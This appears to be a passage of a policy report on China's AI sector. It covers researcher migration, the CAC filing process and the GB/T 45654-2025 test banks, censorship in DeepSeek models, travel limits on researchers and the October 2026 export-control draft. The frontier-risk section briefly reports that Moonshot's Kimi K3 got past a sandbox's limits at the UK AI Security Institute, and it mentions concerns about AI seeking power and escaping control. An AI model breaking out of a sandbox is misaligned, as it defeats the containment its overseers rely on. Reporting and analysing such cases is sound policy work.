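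The other returnees were also unusually successful. One more founded a start-up, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. A count of ten people therefore understates what China gained. But Moonshot's success depended on Chinese investors and staff as well as Yang's time in America, and someone with a purely Chinese education might have built something similar, as DeepSeek's R1 team did.

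Moves from American labs have become more frequent since then. Three recruitment firms in China and San Francisco told the Financial Times in 2026 that they had helped more than 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in 12 months, up from a handful the year before. Several researchers have gone to large Chinese companies:

- Wu Yonghui, a former vice president at Google who helped develop its Gemini models, leads research at ByteDance's AI division.
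- Zhou Hao left Google DeepMind for Alibaba.
- Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent.

Another former OpenAI scientist, Roger Jiang, founded a robotics company in Shenzhen.

Thirty people a year is a small number compared with the Chinese researchers who remain in the United States. About 8,800 NeurIPS authors worked there in 2025, and roughly 35% of authors at American institutions had Chinese first degrees. That gives some 3,000 people, of whom thirty would be about 1%. This is only a rough comparison, because the recruiters handle only some of the moves and not everyone they place publishes at NeurIPS. People also move in the other direction. Meta, for example, has hired AI engineers from Alibaba.

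For labs other than DeepSeek, the evidence covers a few prominent people rather than whole teams. Researchers with American experience hold leading positions at Moonshot and ByteDance, and Alibaba has recruited at least one researcher from Google DeepMind. These labs may rely on returnees more than DeepSeek does, but a few appointments are weak evidence of where hundreds of engineers trained.

### Reasons for staying and returning

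Much of the evidence on motives comes from interviews, which can show that a reason matters to some people but not how common it is. Surveys cover more people but mainly measure intentions, and the results of two recent ones seem to conflict. In a census of people who received research doctorates in the United States between July 2023 and June 2024, four out of five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals intended to stay. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59% planned to return, up from 38% a year earlier.

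These results are compatible. The LinkedIn survey included students in other countries and took place later, after US policy had tightened. The census covered people who had already finished their studies. Neither was limited to AI, where job prospects in both the US and China are better than in most fields. The census is stronger evidence because it covers nearly the whole group, but it is two years old.

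**Visas.** Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas since 2018, which left some students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. The Trump administration has since added a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. One engineer told the Wall Street Journal (republished in Mint) that he was afraid to leave the United States while on an H-1B in case he couldn't get back in. There is no good estimate of how many AI researchers have left because of visa rules.

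Suspicion in the United States may push some Chinese researchers to leave. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. American prosecutors had brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' links to China. The survey is better evidence than individual stories, but it covered all academic fields, and most of those who felt profiled may still have stayed.

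Accounts differ on whether Chinese companies match American pay for AI researchers. A headhunter in Beijing, who has a commercial interest in advertising high offers, said some Chinese clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. The Financial Times reported that top AI researchers in China now earn more after allowing for taxes and living costs, but The Wall Street Journal found that American companies still generally pay much more. Chinese companies probably match American pay for a small number of stars but not for most staff.

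Of all the reasons for returning, the chance to do frontier work fits the timing best, because more people have returned as China's labs have grown. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, in the article carried by KrASIA, that it was possible to work at the frontier in China too. Sheehan said there were very few such opportunities five or ten years ago. Some returnees also said it was hard for Chinese employees to become leaders in American companies.

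**Family and daily life.** Early-career researchers who spoke to The Economist cited closeness to family, a strong job market and interesting work as attractions of working in China. Some still preferred the American research environment and complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. Family ties can also keep people in the United States, especially if they have raised children there.

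### What recruitment schemes offer

Chinese authorities add their own incentives. The Qiming Plan, a government recruitment programme, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and subsidies worth more than $700,000 for qualified returnees. Shanghai's Pudong district offers outstanding young scientists up to about $14.7 million in project funding. Another Shanghai district offers people who have held senior positions abroad, or who are under 40 with overseas experience, living allowances of nearly $300,000 and free or cheap office space for start-ups.

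Published terms show what the authorities offer, but not how many AI researchers accepted or whether they would have returned anyway. Qiming's salary is unlikely to sway someone who can earn as much at a Chinese company as at Google. Professors probably care more about research grants and laboratory funding, and founders about office space and subsidies. Researchers joining the frontier labs are likely to be drawn more by the labs' own offers than by the state's.

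The schemes have had little success with people who have no earlier connection to China. The government has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants for foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But for every 30 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees working in the United States, the Carnegie Endowment found only one with an American first degree working in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one. The newer ratio compares where people were working, regardless of when they moved, though some news reports treated it as a comparison of moves during 2025. It leaves out returnees such as Yang, because their first degrees are Chinese.

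## What the state checks before a model reaches the public

A Chinese lab doesn't need permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to design, train or internally test a model. To offer the model to the public in mainland China, the lab must assess its safety, file both the algorithm and the service with the authorities, and label the content the model generates. Most of the checks concern the model's answers, but some cover its training data.

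### From laboratory to launch

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. A lab in Shanghai that has just trained a new chatbot would go through these steps:

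1. Safety assessment. The lab tests the model and its training data against a national standard and records the results.
2. Service filing. The lab applies through Shanghai's cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally and issues a number.
3. Algorithm filing. Under rules from 2022, the lab describes its algorithm and submits a self-assessment. Once the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to file them.
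4. Labelling. The lab adds a visible notice that AI made the content and a hidden label in the file's metadata.
5. Launch. The service displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place.

Apps that call a model someone else has already filed can register with the local cyberspace office through a shorter process. This normally avoids a review of the underlying model's training, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), from a company that helps foreign firms enter China. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy needs a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026). So a shop that connects its chatbot to DeepSeek's servers only has to register, but one that downloads DeepSeek's weights and hosts them for customers has to file.

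China has no single AI law. The main texts in force in December 2026 are these:

| Text | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File the algorithm |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Assess security, use lawful training data, prevent banned content |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Test training data, answers and refusals |
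| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | General provisions on AI ethics and risk monitoring |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | 2026 | Review data selection and model design |
| Measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Carry out an extra assessment of AI companions |

The rules on human-like AI cover services that simulate a personality and offer lasting emotional support. They bar these services from flattering users excessively or encouraging emotional dependence, according to Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). Triggers for the extra assessment include a launch, a major technical change, and reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to a legal analysis, Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* (2026). Ordinary work assistants and research tools are exempt unless they offer a continuing emotional relationship.

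### The question banks and pass marks

The tests come from GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. But its stated purpose is to support filing and registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax helped draft it.

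The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a category that runs from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The lab builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

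| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination categories, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. These minimums determine the topics of 1,130 questions, and the lab chooses the topics of the other 870. At least 400 questions must come from the "socialist core values" category.

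A model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary heroes, among other subjects. The model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics in acceptable terms and recognise when a question goes too far. Training a model to do this is harder than blocking a list of words, although the standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

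With samples this small, a lab has to aim well above the pass mark. A model that needlessly refuses exactly 5% of ordinary questions would exceed the limit of 15 refusals in more than 40% of random samples of 300. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true refusal rate of about 3.3%. The same calculation applies to the questions it must refuse.

The lab writes its own test questions and could make them easy, so officials also test models with questions the lab hasn't seen and can't fully prepare for. People involved in the process told the Financial Times in 2024 that these questions often concerned political sensitivities and Xi Jinping.

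### How the rules reach into training

The Interim Measures' main requirements for training concern data. Neither they nor the standard limits a model's size, architecture, training method or computing budget. The Interim Measures encourage the use of "safe and reliable" chips but do not require it.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the lab has to check a sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the lab must leave out the whole source, including its harmless pages. The lab has to check again after collection. It may use foreign data but has to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard doesn't specify a ratio.

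The lab then filters all the data and tests what remains. People check a sample of 4,000 items, at least 96% of which must be acceptable, and software checks a sample of a tenth of the data, at least 98% of which must be acceptable. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so a tenth would be nearly 3 trillion. Software can check that much, but the lab has to build the check into its data preparation.

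Other requirements affect how the lab organises its work:

- It has to treat the safety of answers as a main measure of quality during training.
- A reviewer must approve every example in the data that teaches the model safe behaviour.
- The lab has to look for backdoors in the model and separate its training systems from those that serve users.
- If inspectors ask, it must explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works.

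A developer who denies infringing someone's rights may also have to show a court its data sources and how it trained the model. This comes from an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, described in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026). The court considers it generally lawful to train on personal information that people have made public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has objected or the use seriously affects them.

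Two drafts could change these duties. Article 59 of a proposed revision of China's general internet rules would require training itself to follow socialist core values, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* (2026). The government had not adopted the revision by late August. A November draft from the National Data Administration would instead let companies cite the reasonable precautions they took as grounds for reduced liability, as reported in 經濟通's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

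### What the research exemption covers

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a model on unfiltered data, try a new architecture or let staff use an unfinished system without filing anything under these rules.

It is less clear whether the rules cover services sold to businesses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) thought that products for companies, security tools and scientific uses might be exempt. But the Interim Measures also cover services delivered through a programming interface, and a business customer may pass the model's answers on to the public, so a lab cannot rely on selling access to companies to avoid the rules.

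A service offered only abroad falls outside the Interim Measures, although since October 2026 companies have had to register certain exports of AI technology in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Interim Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights. They regulate services, and offering weights for download may not count as a service by itself.

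The exemption is narrower in practice because pretraining is so expensive that a lab is unlikely to train one large model for research and another for the public. A lab that plans to sell its model in China has good reason to apply the data rules from the start. It can still run smaller experiments as it likes, and most training methods don't depend on whether the data includes banned political content.

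Newer trial measures on ethics review, issued by ten government departments in April 2026, apply more directly to research. The review covers the choice of training data and the design of algorithms and models, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). A 2025 draft had called for a second, expert review of some projects, including systems for steering public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Ethics review could therefore delay an experiment that never leads to a product. The ministry began with a pilot in selected provinces in May, according to People's Daily Online's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

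### How much time and work approval takes

Companies get through the process in large numbers. The CAC publishes a running total every two months:

| Date in 2026 | Services with a full filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

Full filings rose by 26% in four months, while registrations, the shorter route, rose by 60%. These percentages are based on figures from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Shanghai alone had 211 services by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

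ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these numbers don't show how many models or companies China has. The numbers also leave out applicants who failed, gave up or are still waiting. The CAC completes about two filings a day, but that could mean a quick process or a long queue.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision on the service as a whole. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. Staff asked other companies what to change, and the company passed on its second attempt. The process took months. This is one company's experience from when the system was newer, but it shows that applicants could not always tell what officials wanted.

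The tests take little work for a frontier lab. For a text model, the hand-checked samples total 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 questions on refusals. If each took two minutes, one person would need about 190 hours. Filtering the data and training the model to pass take much more work, which would be a greater burden for a start-up with few staff than for Alibaba.

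Updates seem to cause labs less trouble with the regulator than a first launch. The standard requires a lab to repeat its own assessment after an important update. But labs revise their models often, and in September and October the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, so most updates probably don't go through the national procedure again. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

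### Censorship in hosted services and released weights

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's original output, before any other software has processed it. A lab therefore has to train acceptable political answers into the model rather than just place a filter between it and the user. The effects of that training remain in the weights when someone downloads the model. The hosted service has further controls, such as checking what users type and suspending those who repeatedly enter banned content.

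Tests of DeepSeek's 2025 models point to censorship both in the models themselves and in a separate filter on its app. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh and colleagues found that R1 refused many politically sensitive questions that other models answered, even when they ran it on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested downloaded DeepSeek models that year and found that they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Journalists using DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer political questions and then delete the text, which suggests that a separate filter removed it.

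Released weights are less restricted than the hosted service but still censored. Users outside China can reduce the remaining censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original censors. None of these results shows that political training makes a model worse at mathematics or programming, the abilities frontier labs mainly compete on.

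### Rules on frontier risks

The filing tests barely cover the dangers that most concern researchers of frontier AI. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control, though some requests for dangerous help would count as terrorism or violence. A model could pass every test in the standard and still get past the limits of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past those limits at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

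A safety framework published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the principle of preventing loss of control. Both versions are advisory, and a lab can launch a model without showing that it has followed them.

Rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are closer to becoming binding. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued what state media describe as guidelines, calling on developers to detect and block improper behaviour by agents and leave final decisions to users. A mandatory national standard on agent safety was still being drafted in September, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Officials were also studying a broader AI law. For now, labs largely decide for themselves how to test for frontier risks, and the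 state has published no danger threshold at which they must stop training.

### Do the rules burden products or research?

On one reading, the state regulates products and leaves research mostly alone. The legal texts support this, and so does the way the rules developed. After public comments, the government made the 2023 measures more tolerant of immature services than the first draft, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Beijing was trying not to press the industry too hard for fear of falling behind the United States, according to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*.

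The other reading is that unpredictable enforcement makes labs avoid ideas that officials might dislike. Enforcement often comes in campaigns. In one that began in 2025, the CAC targeted unfiled models, weak controls on training data and missing labels, among other things. By June, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq. Companies do change their plans to avoid trouble. Before the rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026, the owners of several leading apps announced that they would close their agent services or move them to separate apps.

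But these examples concern consumer products. The evidence favours the first reading for the six frontier labs, except for training data, where product rules do shape the main model. Three of the labs helped write the standard, so they probably find the process easier to predict than the Hangzhou company did. Self-censorship in research would be hard to detect, because a lab leaves no public record of a project it never started. It is most likely in work related to public opinion or emotional attachment. Such work matters more to MiniMax and ByteDance, which run companion apps, than to DeepSeek.

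## What the state lets people, companies and models take abroad

Senior researchers at several Chinese AI companies need approval before they travel abroad. Officials have forced an American company to reverse its purchase of a Chinese-founded start-up. Since October 2026, labs have also had to register certain transfers of AI technology in advance. Foreign customers can still use Chinese models online, and labs can still publish model weights for download.

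| | People | Companies | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Informal instructions that cite state and commercial secrets | Security reviews of investment, and outbound investment rules since July 2026 | Foreign Trade Law and a catalogue of controlled technologies |
| Coverage | Founders, executives and researchers in advanced AI work, by unpublished criteria | Chinese-founded start-ups, even some that have moved abroad, and Chinese investors | Anyone exporting a listed technology |
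| Decision-makers | Unnamed authorities, often through the employer | Planning commission and Ministry of Commerce | Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Known practice | Staff have handed in passports | Meta had to give up Manus | DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered |

### Passports and permission to travel

DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports in March 2025. *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, a May 2026 article in The Next Web, dates the start of the controls to "earlier this year", but also places the DeepSeek case in March, shortly after the company released its R1 model. R1 came out in January 2025, so the controls began a year earlier than the article suggests.

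Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire know-how, and that the US government might detain executives to use them as bargaining chips.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to other private companies. According to a summary, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), people at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other employers must get approval before going abroad if the government considers their AI work strategically important. The limits apply to founders and executives as well as researchers, but it is unclear whether seniority or role determines who needs approval. China has for years held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of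 state-owned enterprises, but applying the practice to private AI companies is new.

The legal basis is vague. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before leaving the country. Employers have told researchers that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets, but the reports don't say that officials have formally classified lab staff under this law. The Next Web reports that some researchers hear the rule is company policy and others hear it is government guidance, and it calls the result an exit ban without judicial review. A researcher whose employer keeps their passport may have no written decision to challenge.

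Nearly everything known about the 2026 limits comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story, but repetition doesn't strengthen the evidence. The 2025 reports about DeepSeek provide some independent support, so the practice very probably exists. Its scale is much less certain. The Next Web mentions several thousand researchers without explaining the number. That would be a large share of the roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors working in China. If the limits apply only to senior staff at a few companies, they could affect hundreds of people.

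None of these reports names a lab researcher who was refused permission to travel or who missed a conference. This is only weak evidence that officials approve most trips, because researchers who expect a refusal may not apply, and those who are refused have good reason to keep quiet. The best-known people officials have kept in China are the co-founders of Manus, whose case concerned the sale of a company.

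### The reversal of the Manus sale

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and the planning commission then led a security review. In April 2026 the commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Officials also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to Nusca.

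The order showed that moving to Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Officials could pressure its founders in person, and they could treat its technology as Chinese because its developers had created it in China. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government had also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, doesn't name the other start-ups or report any findings.

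The export rules that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October would create a second obstacle to future sales of this kind. They cover a change in the owner or "actual controller" of listed technology from a Chinese to a foreign party. ChinaTalk argues that this turns the Manus decision into a general rule, because officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence instead of relying on an investment review.

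Under the new wording, a foreign investor's minority stake that changes neither ownership nor control would not by itself trigger registration, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis in The National Law Review, *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The ministry has not explained how it will treat groups in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business through contracts, so founders who use this structure cannot be sure which changes of ownership require registration.

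### Rules on sending staff and giving advice

A company can transfer technology without sending any files if its engineers go abroad and rebuild the product there. China's outbound investment rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026, restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", organising people to work in other countries, giving remote technical guidance and arranging training abroad, according to the translation in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

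The restriction applies to technology whose export China prohibits, so it is narrower than a ban on sending engineers abroad. In the current catalogue, the entries most directly about AI are on the "restricted" list, which means companies can export that technology with a licence. If officials read "prohibits" literally, the clause therefore affects little of a frontier lab's ordinary work for now. The October draft would add six AI entries to the "prohibited" list. The clause would also cover much more if officials applied it to restricted technology exported without a licence.

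The safest course for a lab with an office in Singapore is to keep unpublished methods in China and have the Singapore office handle sales and customer support. This limits what its staff abroad can do, even if officials never enforce the clause.

### From the July talks to the October draft

The Ministry of Commerce has kept a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports under the Foreign Trade Law since 2001. Article 20 also lets the ministry temporarily restrict a technology before adding it to the catalogue, with approval from the State Council (China's cabinet), according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. AI entered the catalogue in 2020, when the government added personalised recommendation technology and AI interfaces after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets. Both remain in the version that took effect in July 2025.

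In June and early July 2026 the ministry met leading technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, along with officials from the planning commission. Two of them said the proposals covered both closed and open models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may fund AI start-ups.

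The sources were anonymous, but later statements support the outline of what they said. The ministry has said it consulted major companies while preparing the October draft, and an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV dates that work to the first half of the year.

At a roundtable in May, some Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confining them to domestic use, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The draft that the ministry published on 16 October is much milder. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exports of six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and the other 17 would require licences, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

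The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category, and powerful agents designed for critical infrastructure, defence or government. The restricted group includes methods for designing AI chips and for linking more than 10,000 of them in a cluster, both of which Huawei develops. Products made with a listed technology are exempt, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Huawei could therefore still sell its Ascend systems abroad but might need a licence to share their design.

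### Which large models need a licence

A lab would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure at the time of export.

Core technology means the weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, architecture, and methods for improving training or speeding up inference. A lab could therefore need a licence to send its training code abroad even if it keeps the weights in China.

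The draft treats models trained on "important data" as a separate category for control. The Cyberspace Administration of China uses this term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The CCTV-linked account said the restriction applies to these models whatever their size, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as its own entry with its own exceptions. Bloomberg's report on the draft, carried in The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), seems to be mistaken in saying that such models must also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking to be restricted.

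The entry on important data has two exceptions. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and three conditions hold: the data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the lab has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, the limit for Z.ai's GLM-5, which used 28.5 trillion, would be 28.5 billion. The tests of computing power, size and ranking still apply under either exception.

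No Chinese model released by 20 October met the computing test. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The mixture-of-experts models that Chinese labs favour need little computation for their size. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on 333 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as GLM-5 was trained on.

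The size test will therefore affect many more models. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 exceeded 2 trillion parameters in October. DeepSeek is training a model of about that size, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A lab could stay below the limit by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking test might still apply to it.

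That ranking test is the hardest to predict because it covers overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap, popular model could qualify without being among the most capable. In the week of 5 October, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were all Chinese. The top three were small or low-cost "Flash" models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, according to World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*. Although Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, cautioned that OpenRouter does not represent the whole market, officials could still use its figures.

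### How the draft would treat Kimi K3

At 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the size test, which is enough to bring its core technology under control. It falls short on computing power, and it may or may not rank in the top ten on a given measure. Moonshot has not disclosed whether the model's training data included important data. But the draft excludes technology that is already public, such as K3's weights. What matters in practice is what the company wants to send abroad:

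| Moonshot's plan | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreign customers use K3 through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence for this use |
| Let an American cloud company run K3's published weights | No licence for the weights |
| Publish the weights of a larger successor | Licence by the automatic route |
| Run an unpublished successor on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly by the automatic route |
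| Give a foreign customer the unpublished successor to run itself | Ordinary licence |
| Sell K3's unpublished training code to a foreign partner | Ordinary licence |

Moonshot could therefore continue its talks with American cloud companies about hosting K3 under the draft, at least for the published weights. Any unpublished software it supplied to make the model run faster could need a licence. A successor would not count as public until Moonshot released it, so the company would have to go through the automatic route first.

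The ministry told journalists, in answers IT之家 published in full, that the automatic route should let companies export almost as soon as they apply. It has not yet set out the procedure. For an ordinary licence, a company needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it starts serious negotiations, and then the licence itself. Foreign customers may not be willing to wait for both.

The exemption for online access also has limits. If a lab serves foreign users from computers in China, the weights stay in the country. If it moves a restricted model's unpublished weights to a data centre in Singapore to give users faster answers, it exports them, even though users see only a website. The ministry has offered automatic licensing to labs that use their own clouds or build and run their own computing centres abroad, but has not made clear whether this includes rented data centres, which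 many Chinese labs depend on for foreign chips. Lightweight versions that run on a customer's phone or computer are exempt, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

### Registration and what has happened since October

The catalogue changes are still a draft, but the duty to register took effect as soon as the ministry published it. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other situations that require registration. Companies must also register exports begun but not completed by 16 October, and they must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

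Companies register on the ministry's online platform, separately from the domestic filing that public AI services need. A company reports the recipient, the user, the purpose and the level of secrecy. It also has to describe exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license.

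On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-linked account, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use abroad. *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026) calls this an approval, but under the published rules registration is only a filing. The post apparently named no particular models. The two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

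The announcement shows that two labs could finish the process within six days, but not how the ministry would treat a difficult application. DeepSeek had no released model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, so it must have registered on another ground, for an unreleased model or as a precaution. Foreign users gained nothing new, since DeepSeek's models were already available to them, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out.

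The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals. Labs have continued to publish their work in the meantime. DeepSeek, for example, published DeepInfer on 1 December. Faster inference is one of the techniques in the draft, so this was the kind of release that the ministry says it wants to make easy.

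Other companies have become more cautious. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model in November without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of new models to carry out cyberattacks. The timing suggests that the draft played a part, but the companies had other reasons too. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers cannot download, and American labs had restricted their models' cyber abilities for months. Z.ai was already carrying out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft.

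### Security and control

The ministry mainly argues that criminals or other hostile groups could use advanced AI to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were also worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, against China.

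State media add the economic argument that China is keeping companies and knowledge it would otherwise lose under foreign pressure. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* notes that the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain also control exports of advanced technology. It blames American investment restrictions for pushing Chinese start-ups abroad, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

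The security argument is convincing for the ban on malicious-code tools but explains the rest of the draft poorly. A model is not dangerous just because it has 2 trillion parameters or many users. Publishing a model's weights would qualify for the automatic route, even though anyone could then download them, including the hackers the ministry wants to stop. Giving the same weights to a single known customer would require an ordinary licence. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep companies and unpublished know-how under Chinese control while open models continue to gain users abroad.

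A defender of the draft could reply that even an automatic licence gives officials notice before a powerful model becomes public. If the final procedure lets officials use that notice to stop a release, the automatic route will be a real safety check, but labs will also lose some of their freedom to publish.

### Costs to the labs

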